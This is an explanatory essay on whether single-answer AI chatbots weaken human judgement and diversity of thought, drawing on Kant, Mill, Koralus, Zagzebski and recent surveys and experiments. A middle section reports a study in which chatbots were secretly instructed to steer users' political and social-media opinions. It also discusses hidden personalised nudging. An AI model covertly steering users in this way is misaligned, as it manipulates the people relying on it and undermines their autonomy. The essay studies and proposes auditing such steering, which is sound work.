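# Cognitive pluralism and human agency in AI design: do single answering systems weaken human judgement?

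## What is an AI oracle, and which human values does it put at stake?

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that people use as a source of finished answers. Users accept or reject each answer without having helped to reach it. Philosophers, psychologists and software designers disagree about how this habit affects people. Critics think it weakens people's ability to judge for themselves. They also think it makes a society's thinking more uniform, because so many people ask the same few systems. Others think it is reasonable to rely on a good source, as people have always done with doctors, encyclopedias and maps. Much of the dispute would remain even if the answers were always correct, because it concerns what receiving them does to the user.

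### From a list of links to one answer

Suppose a woman is wondering whether her 79-year-old father should stop driving. She uses a traditional search engine and gets links to the licensing authority's rules, a charity's checklist of warning signs, a medical article on reaction times, a newspaper report of a crash, and a forum where other people discuss the same question about their parents. She opens three of them and notices that the charity is very concerned about isolation, which the newspaper report doesn't mention. She then has to decide how much her father's independence should count against a small risk to strangers.

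Later she asks a chatbot. Her question is longer this time because she can mention his eyesight and the lack of a bus in the village. (Queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.) The chatbot replies with four tidy paragraphs, which end by suggesting that he stop driving at night and take an assessment.

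| Step | With a list of links | With a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the question | The woman | The woman |
| Finding possible sources | The search engine | The chatbot |
| Choosing which to read | The woman, steered by the ranking | The chatbot |
| Comparing them where they disagree | The woman | The chatbot |
| Weighing safety against independence | The woman | The chatbot, unless she reopens the question |
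| Accepting or rejecting the conclusion | The woman | The woman |

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes this as a collapse of search, filtering, synthesis and presentation into one interface. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a person who receives one polished response has already left the work of comparing perspectives and spotting gaps to the system.

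Even with a list of results, a search engine decides what appears first, and many people read the top result and stop. Machines have long found and ranked sources, but only recently have they begun to compare and weigh them too. There is some behavioural evidence that people then stop doing this themselves. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed Google use in March 2025 and found that people who met an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than people who didn't. Some of them had presumably asked something that one line could settle, so not clicking doesn't always mean that someone skipped a comparison.

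Nothing forces the woman to use the chatbot as an oracle. She could ask it for the best case against her own view, or demand its sources and read them. The word describes a way of using a system, which a design can make easier or harder. (Writers on AI safety have an older use for it, meaning a powerful system that its builders confine to answering questions so that it can't act on the world. Their concern is containment, which is a separate matter.)

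### How many people ask

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in August 2026 that it had passed one billion active users (CTV News). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Both figures are the companies' own counts, and they don't separate people who want a birthday poem from people who want to know whether to have an operation.

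For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% now use a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT every week, up from 34% in 2025, and 28% use one daily. The uses most relevant to the oracle question involve seeking information. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Common forms of this were researching a topic (24%), asking for advice (20%) and getting factual questions answered (18%).

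Many people see AI answers without looking for them. In the same survey, 57% had seen an AI answer or summary in a search engine in the past week. In the United States, 77% of adults say they see such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% say they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though part of the rise may come from people noticing them more (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). About 70% of US adults use a search engine for news at least occasionally, and common reasons are to verify a story or find out more about it (Reed 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*), so AI summaries now appear in a place where people go to check claims.

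It is less clear whether the list of links is disappearing. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and that AI features were increasing the total number of searches and sending billions of clicks to websites every week. But people who use AI for information told Simon and his colleagues that they now use search engines less. Both can be true, since total searches can rise while some people search less. The figure of "billions of clicks" also means little without knowing how many answers led to no click.

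The most common reason people gave for using AI was speed and ease, at 64%. Only 21% said they use it because its information is more reliable than what they get elsewhere, yet 75% of those who use it for factual questions trust the answers. These figures make it plausible that many people use AI as an oracle, but they don't measure how many do, because someone who asks a chatbot to research a topic and then reads six of its links counts the same as someone who pastes in the answer unread.

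### Three things "monolithic" can mean

Critics often call these systems monolithic, and they can have quite different facts in mind.

In one sense, an AI oracle is a system that answers in a single voice. Popular chatbots speak through one default character, usually a friendly assistant. Ghosh and colleagues trace several harms to that choice, which they describe as "a single, authoritative voice presented as a finished answer". If the voice is the problem, the remedy is to change the interface. They propose a multi-persona interface, in which several AI voices with different stances answer side by side, though all typically run on the same underlying model.

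"Monolithic" can also mean that one model is behind many products. Google's Gemini models power the Gemini app, AI Mode and Ask YouTube, a feature for asking questions about videos. By Pichai's count, more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube in June 2026. Someone who reads an answer in AI Mode and then opens the Gemini app to confirm it is consulting the same family of models twice. She needs a model with a different training history, not more answers from the same family, and probably a label telling her which model she is already using.

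Another case is the single provider, a company that serves a large share of everyone and writes the rules its models follow. The remedies come from competition policy and public provision, such as making it easy to switch or funding alternatives. The market is concentrated, but shares are shifting. Early in 2026 OpenAI claimed six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants then fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to figures Rijo cites from the measurement firm Comscore, which gave no panel sizes or margins of error. Two companies still handled about four fifths of those prompts in June. Weekly users in the survey by Simon and colleagues used about two systems each on average, so a person with exactly one oracle is already not quite typical.

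Fixing one of these conditions can leave the others in place. Four personas on one model may sound different but make the same mistake. Breaking up a dominant provider would still leave each user with one confident assistant.

### What people stand to lose

The value most at risk from uniformity is cognitive pluralism, a term with an earlier use in philosophy. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich used it for the claim that people reason in substantially different ways, and for the more controversial claim that more than one way of reasoning can be good. In *Cognitive Pluralism* (2016), Steven Horst applied the term to the individual mind. He argues that a mind understands the world through many partial models, each suited to its own domain, such as how objects fall or what other people want, and that there may be no way to merge them into one consistent picture.

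In the argument about AI design, cognitive pluralism refers to the value of keeping many ways of reasoning and many independent sources of judgement in a society as a whole. Stich's more controversial claim, that several ways of reasoning are good, gives one reason to want this. If he is right, losing all but one is a loss even when the remaining one works well. A a simpler reason is that people can find errors in one source by checking it against independent ones.

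For the individual, the central value is judgement, the ability to weigh reasons and reach a view one can defend, including about what is right. The woman can look up crash rates but not how much her father's freedom is worth, so letting an oracle weigh the reasons for her matters more than letting it find the facts.

Two further values are agency and autonomy, and a person can have one without the other. Agency is the ability to act effectively on one's own ends. Autonomy is self-rule, which means making one's own judgements. In one version of the example, the woman lets an AI assistant handle everything. By the evening it has booked the assessment, opened a taxi account and drafted a kind letter to her father. She has agency, because the matter is settled as she wanted. But the assistant ranked safety above independence, and she never asked herself whether she agreed, so that judgement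 wasn't her own. Her brother has autonomy but very little agency. He refuses all such help, has read widely and knows exactly what he thinks matters, but six months later he still hasn't worked out how to arrange an assessment.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that anyone living among capable AI systems must either refuse them and become ineffective, or accept them and drift into what he calls "autocomplete for life".

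AI might weaken human judgement through cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Offloading isn't harmful in itself, and people do it whenever they write a shopping list. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that writing, arithmetic and computers mostly reorganised mental work without causing a decline. They think generative AI differs because it also takes over evaluating and recommending, which earlier tools left to people.

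Deskilling is a lasting decline in what a person can do without the tool, and offloading may or may not lead to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even experts whose skills are intact can show it when they are busy. To counter it, designers sometimes add friction, a deliberate step that makes users think before accepting the AI's answer, such as committing to their own answer first. Friction makes the tool less convenient, and people say they use it for convenience.

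Homogenisation is the growing similarity of different people's ideas, wording or decisions. It describes a group, so it can happen even while each member gets better answers than before. One possible cause is an aggregator, a system that pools many people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Homogenisation is not necessarily bad. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that by flattening knowledge within specialised fields, AI turns it into consistent modules that people can recombine across fields. The benefit depends on users questioning and reworking the output, because simply deferring to it brings only the flattening.

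### Three claims to keep apart

The case against AI oracles usually rests on some mixture of the following claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **AI help weakens judgement.** Testing this means comparing people who have the help with people who don't, and looking at how well they reason, check and decide.
- **A single source is worse than several.** Here everyone in the comparison should have AI help, and only the number of voices, models or providers should vary.
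- **The loss lasts.** Nobody can find this out without taking the system away and measuring again, preferably some weeks later.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A chatbot might make people careless while they use it but have no lasting effect. Using three systems might make people as careless as using one. A person might permanently lose the ability to write a difficult letter, and lose it as quickly with four competing systems as with one.

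Ghosh and colleagues join the claims into one causal chain. They argue that the single-persona design creates an illusion of authority, which reduces reflective thinking and so leads to deskilling and narrower opinions. Each link is plausible, but their paper is a narrative review with no new experiment, and a finding that chatbot users think less than non-users can't show that the single voice is the cause. They call for studies of plural interfaces with real users, which would provide the comparison their argument needs. Gutoreva and colleagues give the most severe version of the claim of lasting loss. In a position paper, they take up the idea of a "Sovereignty Trap", a point at which independent judgement becomes too hard for people to win back. They present it as a risk, and measuring it would require repeated tests of the same people without the system.

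## Why might relying on one source of answers weaken a person's judgement?

Kant raised this worry in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784). He mocked people who see no need to think because they have a book to understand for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a physician to decide their diet. He called this condition tutelage, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else, and blamed it on laziness and cowardice rather than a lack of intelligence. He also noticed that tutelage is hard to escape, because people who have never had a chance to use their own reason stumble when they try, and this discourages them.

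John Stuart Mill objected to borrowed opinions even when they are true. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that someone who doesn't know the grounds of a true belief, and couldn't answer the commonest objections to it, holds it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". After a while even the meaning fades and only the phrases remain. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the arguments are on one side. In morals, politics and the business of life, he thought, most of the work lies in dealing with the case for other opinions, and one has to hear that case from people who believe it. That is a demanding standard. A chatbot that speaks in a single voice fails it however fairly it lists the objections. (So, probably, would several AI personas, since a persona can argue for a view that nobody holds.)

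Koralus has worked out the fullest version of the argument for AI. With some help from other writers on the matter of skill, it comes to five claims:

1. Judgement needs practice, and someone who keeps receiving finished answers gets too little of it.
2. People can't solve this by refusing AI help, because without it they will become ineffective.
3. A system that helps people choose also steers them, through what it puts first and what it leaves out.
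4. When one provider steers very many people, they lose chances to find out that the steering is wrong.
5. A judgement is a person's own only if it would survive the questions she ought to consider, and steering often produces judgements that wouldn't.

If all five claims are true, people who rely on an oracle lose some of their skill and autonomy. Only the claim about steering very many people requires a monolithic system, meaning a single provider. The other four would apply equally to someone who took finished answers from six competing companies, so they are not evidence that one source is worse than several.

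### Does judgement need practice?

Mill compared the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this idea for moral skill in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Drawing on Aristotle, she argues that people learn to see what a situation calls for by repeatedly acting in real situations, much as they learn a craft. Automated machine tools deprived skilled machinists of such practice. She worries that autonomous weapons and care robots could do the same to soldiers and carers, who would no longer face the situations in which people learn restraint or compassion. She thinks moral skill is necessary for becoming good but not sufficient, because a person may have it and not care to use it.

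If the woman who is wondering whether her father should stop driving handled it herself, she would have to notice that he goes quiet when she mentions his licence, decide whether to raise the subject before or after his eye test, and find words that don't humiliate him. She practises less of this if a chatbot drafts the letter. Using a chatbot once hardly matters, and Vallor's worry becomes serious only if oracles take over a large share of such occasions. The surveys of AI use don't show whether that is happening, because they count the people who ask for advice but not the decisions those people still make unaided.

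Practice also has to come with feedback. Many people have made family decisions for forty years without getting better at it. An assistant that pointed out what the woman had overlooked might teach her more than another decade of managing alone. Vallor allows for this possibility, as the word "upskilling" in her title suggests.

Gutoreva and colleagues argue that the loss is in a more specific skill, which psychologists call source monitoring. This means keeping track of where a claim came from, including whether one read it, saw it or worked it out. When the woman reads several websites, she knows that the warning about isolation came from a charity, and she can allow for the charity's concerns. A chatbot combines claims from the charity, the newspaper and the licensing authority into one answer, all in the same tone. Gutoreva and colleagues call this a transfer of epistemic agency, meaning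 that the system takes over judging which claims to believe. The user still feels that she understands because the answer always comes with an explanation, but she no longer has the means to check it.

They criticise delegation without any structure, and would require systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. The problem is therefore partly one of design, since a user who gets links with her answer, and opens them, can still monitor her sources. They also concede that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that its picture of the self-governing individual comes mostly from Western traditions. It may not carry over to cultures where people understand the self through their relations with others.

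### Can people refuse the help?

Koralus's dilemma rules out the simplest way to keep one's judgement in practice, which is to avoid chatbots, because he expects people who refuse AI to become ineffective. They keep facing more choices, and higher stakes, than they can work through, and if their competitors use AI they may eventually lose faith in their ability to get anything done. In the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture* in 2026, he added a reason why people who accept the help would drift away from their own priorities, which is that the gains grow as AI moves higher up the chain of judgement. Stating a broad goal often works better than managing every step, and asking for help in thinking up alternatives looks like an obvious improvement, so it is hard to say when the user's judgement stops being her own.

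The pressure to accept is uneven. Koralus relies heavily on competition, which does affect a programmer whose colleagues all use AI. But the woman deciding about her father's licence has no competitors, and she could use AI all day at work and still talk this decision over with her brother. The dilemma is strongest in paid work and much weaker in private decisions, including many of those where people most want the judgement to be their own. People may still get into the habit of asking a chatbot about such decisions because it is easy, and speed and ease are the reasons users give most often. But that is Kant's explanation, and it leaves people free to stop.

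### Does someone always frame the choice?

Perhaps people could accept the system's help and let it guide them gently towards what is good for them, while keeping every option open. Koralus treats this as an extension of nudging, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes what people do without changing their options. For example, an employer who enrols all staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out will end up with more people in the plan than one who asks them to opt in.

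In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), which Koralus quotes, Sunstein argues that it is pointless to object to nudges in general because people always choose within some setting, which he calls a choice architecture. An employer, for example, can make either enrolment or non-enrolment the default. Forcing staff to answer before they can do anything else is slightly coercive, and the order of the options may still affect what they pick. Sunstein does accept that officials must not nudge for illicit ends, should avoid manipulation, and owe the public transparency.

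Koralus replies that most ways of wording a choice make little difference. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects of any size, and some of the best-known ones shrink as people gain experience. He also cites Maier and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. He thinks Sunstein stretches the word "architecture" too far. Many old towns grew without a planner, and calling their crooked streets urban planning would add nothing. Sunstein does use the word this broadly, and counts even a romantic full moon among the things that shape choices. Koralus separates a setting that nobody designed from one that a government team built to influence people, because a liberal government must distinguish what it does from what it merely allows. He grants that some defaults must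 stay, since deciding everything explicitly would exhaust people's attention.

Sunstein has the stronger argument about chatbots, because a chatbot has to open with something. If it opens with crash statistics, the woman will think first about safety, and if it opens with loneliness, she will think first about her father's evenings. The contrast between planned and unplanned settings doesn't help much, because a model's behaviour comes partly from rules its makers wrote and partly from training whose effects nobody planned in detail. Some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular framing. It still matters who can change the framing and for what purpose, as the limits Sunstein himself sets imply.

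Koralus stresses that framing effects are weak when he answers Sunstein, but his warning about AI depends on their being strong. Both claims can hold only if AI makes framing much more powerful than a pension form does. It could do this by tailoring framing to each person or by extending it to nearly every decision, and Koralus expects it to do both.

### What might people stop learning?

Koralus's larger concern is a society's ability to correct itself. He calls the process he wants to protect decentralised adaptive learning, and draws on Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper for it. In a market, most prices move as buyers and sellers respond to their own circumstances, without anyone setting them. In science, separate teams choose their own questions, review one another's work and compete for funding, and no central office decides what is true. He values these arrangements more for their capacity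 to keep adjusting than for the wealth and knowledge they have produced. A civilisation with only inherited textbooks and instructors to teach them might be right about a great deal, but he doubts that it would still know any of it, because nobody would be testing the old claims against new discoveries.

A sensible default can stop working when circumstances change, as happened with pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension tied to their salary, so it was reasonable not to think about retirement. When employers and governments changed the schemes, the same habit became costly. Automatic enrolment partly solves this problem, often by putting savings into index funds, which track the stock market. But it may also keep people from learning to plan, leaving them badly placed if circumstances change again. Koralus mentions, without predicting it, a future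 in which privately owned AI companies absorb so much of the economy that index funds no longer serve savers well.

An AI adviser controlled by one provider could weaken its users' judgement across most of life. Its advice would rest on a built-in model of how the world works. Users would seldom think through the options that the model ruled out, so they would have few chances to discover that it was mistaken. People also learn what they value partly by making decisions, so an adviser that was always involved could shape the standards by which they later judged it. Outsiders who wanted to influence users would also have only one system to target. Agencies already sell services that get their clients mentioned in ChatGPT's answers, and this pays better when more people depend on the same criteria. Having several providers would offer little protection if their models had trained on the same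 data.

Koralus admits in a footnote that decentralised systems also fail. Spreading decisions around doesn't guarantee openness to new ideas, and the incentives may not reward truth. He points to *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that the American press served powerful interests without needing a censor. He claims only that decentralised processes are necessary for welfare and knowledge, so examples of failure don't refute him, but they do make the comparison with AI less one-sided. People who swap stories about their parents' driving on a forum may hold on to a false belief for years, while a company can correct its model in the next release, though it would still need somebody's independent experience to learn that the model was wrong.

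The argument applies better to societies than to individuals. Each person might do well by accepting the default answer while everyone together learns less. The argument gives a reason to want cognitive pluralism, but it doesn't by itself show that a single answering system makes any particular user worse at judging.

*Farewell to Abundance?* (Oliveira, 2025) makes a related case, drawing on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's view that the world is too rich for any single scheme to capture. It also uses a mechanism described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which social media algorithms that maximise clicks, and so revenue, can do better by making users more predictable. Variety could then shrink without anyone intending it. However, Russell was describing feeds, and applying the mechanism to a chatbot that answers questions would need separate evidence.

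### Can the public see personalised steering?

A warning label on a bottle of soda is public, so everyone sees the same label and can complain about it. But Koralus cites research in which such labels had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were supposed to help, while others reacted more strongly and disliked them. Sunstein has suggested that AI could fix this by fitting each nudge to the person.

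Koralus thinks personalised nudging would make things worse. If one shopper gets a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about. A general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would give people about as little control as a cookie banner does. Personalised nudging would therefore break Sunstein's own rule about transparency.

He goes on to ask who would buy an assistant that confronts them with gruesome warnings they dislike, and infers that someone other than the user would have to control it. That inference is too quick, because people pay for apps that lock them out of their own phones. Such restraint is compatible with autonomy if the user chose it and can end it, and the worry about hidden steering applies when she neither chose it nor can end it.

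### How far can a chatbot steer people covertly?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, directly tested whether a chatbot can covertly steer people's views. They built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT and its rivals, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

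| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift if people were voting on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the sentences about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
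| Time of measurement | In the final survey | Straight after the conversation |

The interval around the one-point shift includes zero, so the covert chatbot may not have moved any votes. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up. The rarity of these conversations doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the covert arguments reached. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Timing may be part of the explanation, since most users took the final survey more than a day after the chatbot's last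 chance to raise basic income.

This is good evidence against the idea that a company could quietly shift a population's politics by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence against Koralus, because the steering he describes doesn't require the assistant to find a chance to raise a topic. A person who asks which pension to choose, or whether her father should drive, has already raised it. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly told the chatbot either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the main covert effect, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

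Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to keep using it, although they trusted and used it about as much as the control group did theirs. So personalised steering isn't completely invisible, but faint suspicions held separately by users don't amount to a public debate. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and check whether the answers become more political. To detect personalised steering, auditors would also have to pose as many different kinds of user.

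The covert chatbot had instructions but no special training in persuasion, and the participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive content. A determined company could try harder to persuade people, at a higher risk of detection. The researchers measured opinions on a policy, and every group used a chatbot throughout, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether using one makes people worse at weighing reasons.

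### When is a judgement one's own?

If some steering is unavoidable, Koralus needs a way to tell which influences leave a person's judgement her own. His test is erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if the person would still hold it, by her own standards, after taking on any of the questions she ought to consider. She has to respond to these questions when they come up, but she doesn't have to go through them all, which would paralyse her.

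He explains this with the example of a fridge. People who stock their fridge with care can decide what to eat by opening the door. They would probably keep to that choice if they stopped to think about their health, or about going out to the shops instead. If the fridge contains mainly cake and champagne, the easiest choice is one they would change on reflection.

Suppose he is in a hurry and orders from a delivery app. He usually gets fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, a choice he would stand by on reflection too. But the app shows him a large sign with the most popular dishes in the area. He worries that he is missing out and orders one of those instead. Fear of missing out isn't a reason he would stand by, and the sign has disrupted a shortcut that worked. This happened even though the app removed no options and told him nothing false, and even though popularity is some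 evidence of quality.

An outside influence can also pass the test. A student who thinks knowledge is simply justified true belief may give up that view when a teacher asks about a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. The new view is the student's own, even though the teacher raised the question.

Erotetic equilibrium is a more lenient test for relying on oracles than Kant or Mill would apply. Suppose a woman accepts a chatbot's suggestion that her father stop driving at night, and the suggestion would survive every question she ought to ask, including how he will get home from his Thursday card game. By this test the judgement can be hers even though she did none of the weighing, as long as she would take those questions seriously if someone raised them. Mill would call it dead dogma. The test therefore can't show that accepting finished answers is bad in itself. It rules out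 only answers that would not survive questioning, so any harm from accepting sound answers must come from lost practice.

Much depends on which questions she ought to consider. Koralus sensibly sets some limits, so that scientists needn't refute the sceptic who suspects an evil demon is deceiving them, and someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't wonder whether there are lovelier friends at another table. For other questions, he relies on communities of inquirers, who often agree on which questions matter even when they disagree about the answers. He admits that nobody can settle the proper range permanently. But whoever chooses the questions can determine the result. If no one brings up loneliness, for example, telling the father to give up his car altogether may look stable.

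The same problem applies to the kind of AI he would prefer, which would ask questions as a good philosophy tutor does. A tutor's own views guide which questions she raises, as he says himself, though her students remain free to answer them differently. In the University of Oxford lecture he went further and said that what separates a philosopher from a sophist, the ancient professional persuader, is seeking the truth, not following a fixed sequence of questions. A user can read the AI's questions but can't see what they are for. She can put the same problem to somebody with different aims and notice which questions the AI didn't ask, and a second source is useful for this even if it is no better than the first.

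## When is it reasonable to defer to a better judge?

Patients who let a cardiologist read their heart scan usually do so because they know she reads scans better than they do. This makes the physician an awkward example for Kant, who includes physicians among the people who do our thinking for us and blames such deference on laziness and cowardice. If an AI system is the better judge of some question, accepting its answer may be just as sensible, and people who insist on working it out alone may be wrong more often.

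### Knowing things at second hand

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the classic defence of such reliance. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. But he often has good reason to think that somebody else has looked into the matter properly, and he argues that this is itself a good reason for belief. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each of them could check a smaller part of it.

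Hardwig calls Kant's ideal that laypeople should think for themselves romantic. People without the training often can't follow an expert's evidence or tell whether it is good. They can ask other experts whom to trust, but then they are relying on those experts. Hardwig thinks that even a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up a little and diagnose himself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't know where a given number in the paper came from. So either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows it. Philosophers call this arrangement the division of cognitive labour, and an AI system might look like one more specialist within it.

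But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. If a chatbot repeats a charity's warning about isolation, for example, someone at the charity must have done the research. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better by spreading its members over rival approaches than by having everyone pursue the most promising one. Individual deference is therefore compatible with cognitive pluralism, as long as enough people keep investigating for themselves.

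Hardwig accepts that laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of being biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Fellow experts can worry less about motives because they can test the arguments directly, but laypeople have little besides motives to judge by. With a chatbot, the corresponding suspicions are about the company that provides it.

### Should a better judge's answer replace your own reasons?

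Suppose the woman from the earlier example feels sure that her father drives safely, and a system with an excellent record disagrees. She could add its answer to her own reasons, or she could set her reasons aside. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends setting them aside. On her view, called preemptionism, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the matter. This applies once the person has conscientiously judged that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than trying to work it out alone. Zagzebski adapts the view from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She thinks that even a satellite navigation system can have this kind of authority, though in a weaker form than a person can, because it involves no relationship of trust.

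The view implies that if the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, quotes this as a separate condition.

Zagzebski sees no conflict between deference and autonomy, since people choose their authorities by their own reflection and can drop them. If a doctor whose advice used to be sane tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, note that people must still be able to appraise an authority in this way. If relying on oracles did weaken judgement, it could also weaken this ability, which makes deference reasonable.

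The main argument for preemptionism concerns track records. Raz argued that someone who always follows a better judge makes mistakes only as often as that judge does, and that deferring only partly will not achieve this. The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that people who disagree with an expert can also suspend belief, which at least avoids believing something false. Zagzebski replied that the expert can also answer "inconclusive", and that people should suspend belief when she does.

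Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, collects more serious objections. One is that an authority may not know the layperson's reasons. The philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and set off in his own plane without explaining. Bocheński followed, but nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered his calculations. Preemptionism also oddly requires a layperson to stop relying on her own reasons when the authority agrees with her, even though the agreement suggests they were good.

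Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks these problems get worse with AI. The system's workings are opaque, it shows no hesitation, and users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the system's answer carries great weight alongside the user's own reasons. In practice, users would defer by default to a system with a demonstrated advantage, but would withhold or reconsider their deference if:

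- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange accepts that few current AI systems would meet this standard for default deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. A chatbot has one advantage over Bocheński's instructor, because the woman can type in her reason and see whether the answer changes. If it does, she still has to decide whether her reason was good or the chatbot changed its answer merely because she objected.

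### When does overriding help?

Simple arithmetic shows how far Raz's argument goes. Take yes-or-no questions, so that overriding an answer means choosing the other one. An adviser is right with probability p. You override a share d of its errors, which corrects them, and a share f of its correct answers, which spoils them. Your own accuracy is then:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Suppose an adviser is right with probability p, and you correct a share d of its errors but wrongly reject a share f of its correct answers. If you never override it, your accuracy is p. Overriding changes your accuracy by (1 − p)d − pf, so it helps only if d/f is greater than p/(1 − p). For example, someone who corrects half of the adviser's errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers has a d/f of 5, so overriding helps them only if the adviser is right less than five-sixths (about 83%) of the time.

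| Adviser's accuracy | d/f needed to break even | This person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 86% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% |

The same checking that raises accuracy by eight points with a weak adviser lowers it by more than nine with a strong one. Out of 1,000 answers from the strongest adviser, 990 are right. The person checking them corrects five of the ten errors but wrongly rejects 99 correct answers. To break even, she could reject only five of the 990. Personal checking is less useful on average with better advisers because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to reject by mistake.

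Raz was still wrong to rule out half-measures. People who override only for a specific good reason can do better than the adviser, even if they are worse judges overall. If the woman overrode the chatbot only when she saw that it had misread her father's age, she would catch few of its errors but would rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If she instead overrode it whenever her own independent opinion differed, and that opinion was right with probability h, then d would equal h and f would equal 1 − h, so she would gain only if h were greater than p.

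In experiments, people mostly fall short of the break-even ratio. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, with over 41,000 human decisions. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the break-even ratio was about 3.3. When the AI contradicted people's own view, they accepted 34% of its correct advice and rejected 80% of its wrong advice. Correct contradictions made up 21% of all cases and wrong ones 13%, so people rejected about 45% of all the AI's wrong answers (d) and about 18% of its correct ones (f), a ratio of 2.5. At those rates people are right about 73.5% of the time, compared with 77% if they had accepted every answer. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice beat the AI alone.

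The margin was narrower in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). Participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and 18.4% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.9. Their accuracy of 66.1% implies that the AI was right about two thirds of the time, so overriding would improve accuracy only if the ratio exceeded 2. Participants were therefore about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every recommendation.

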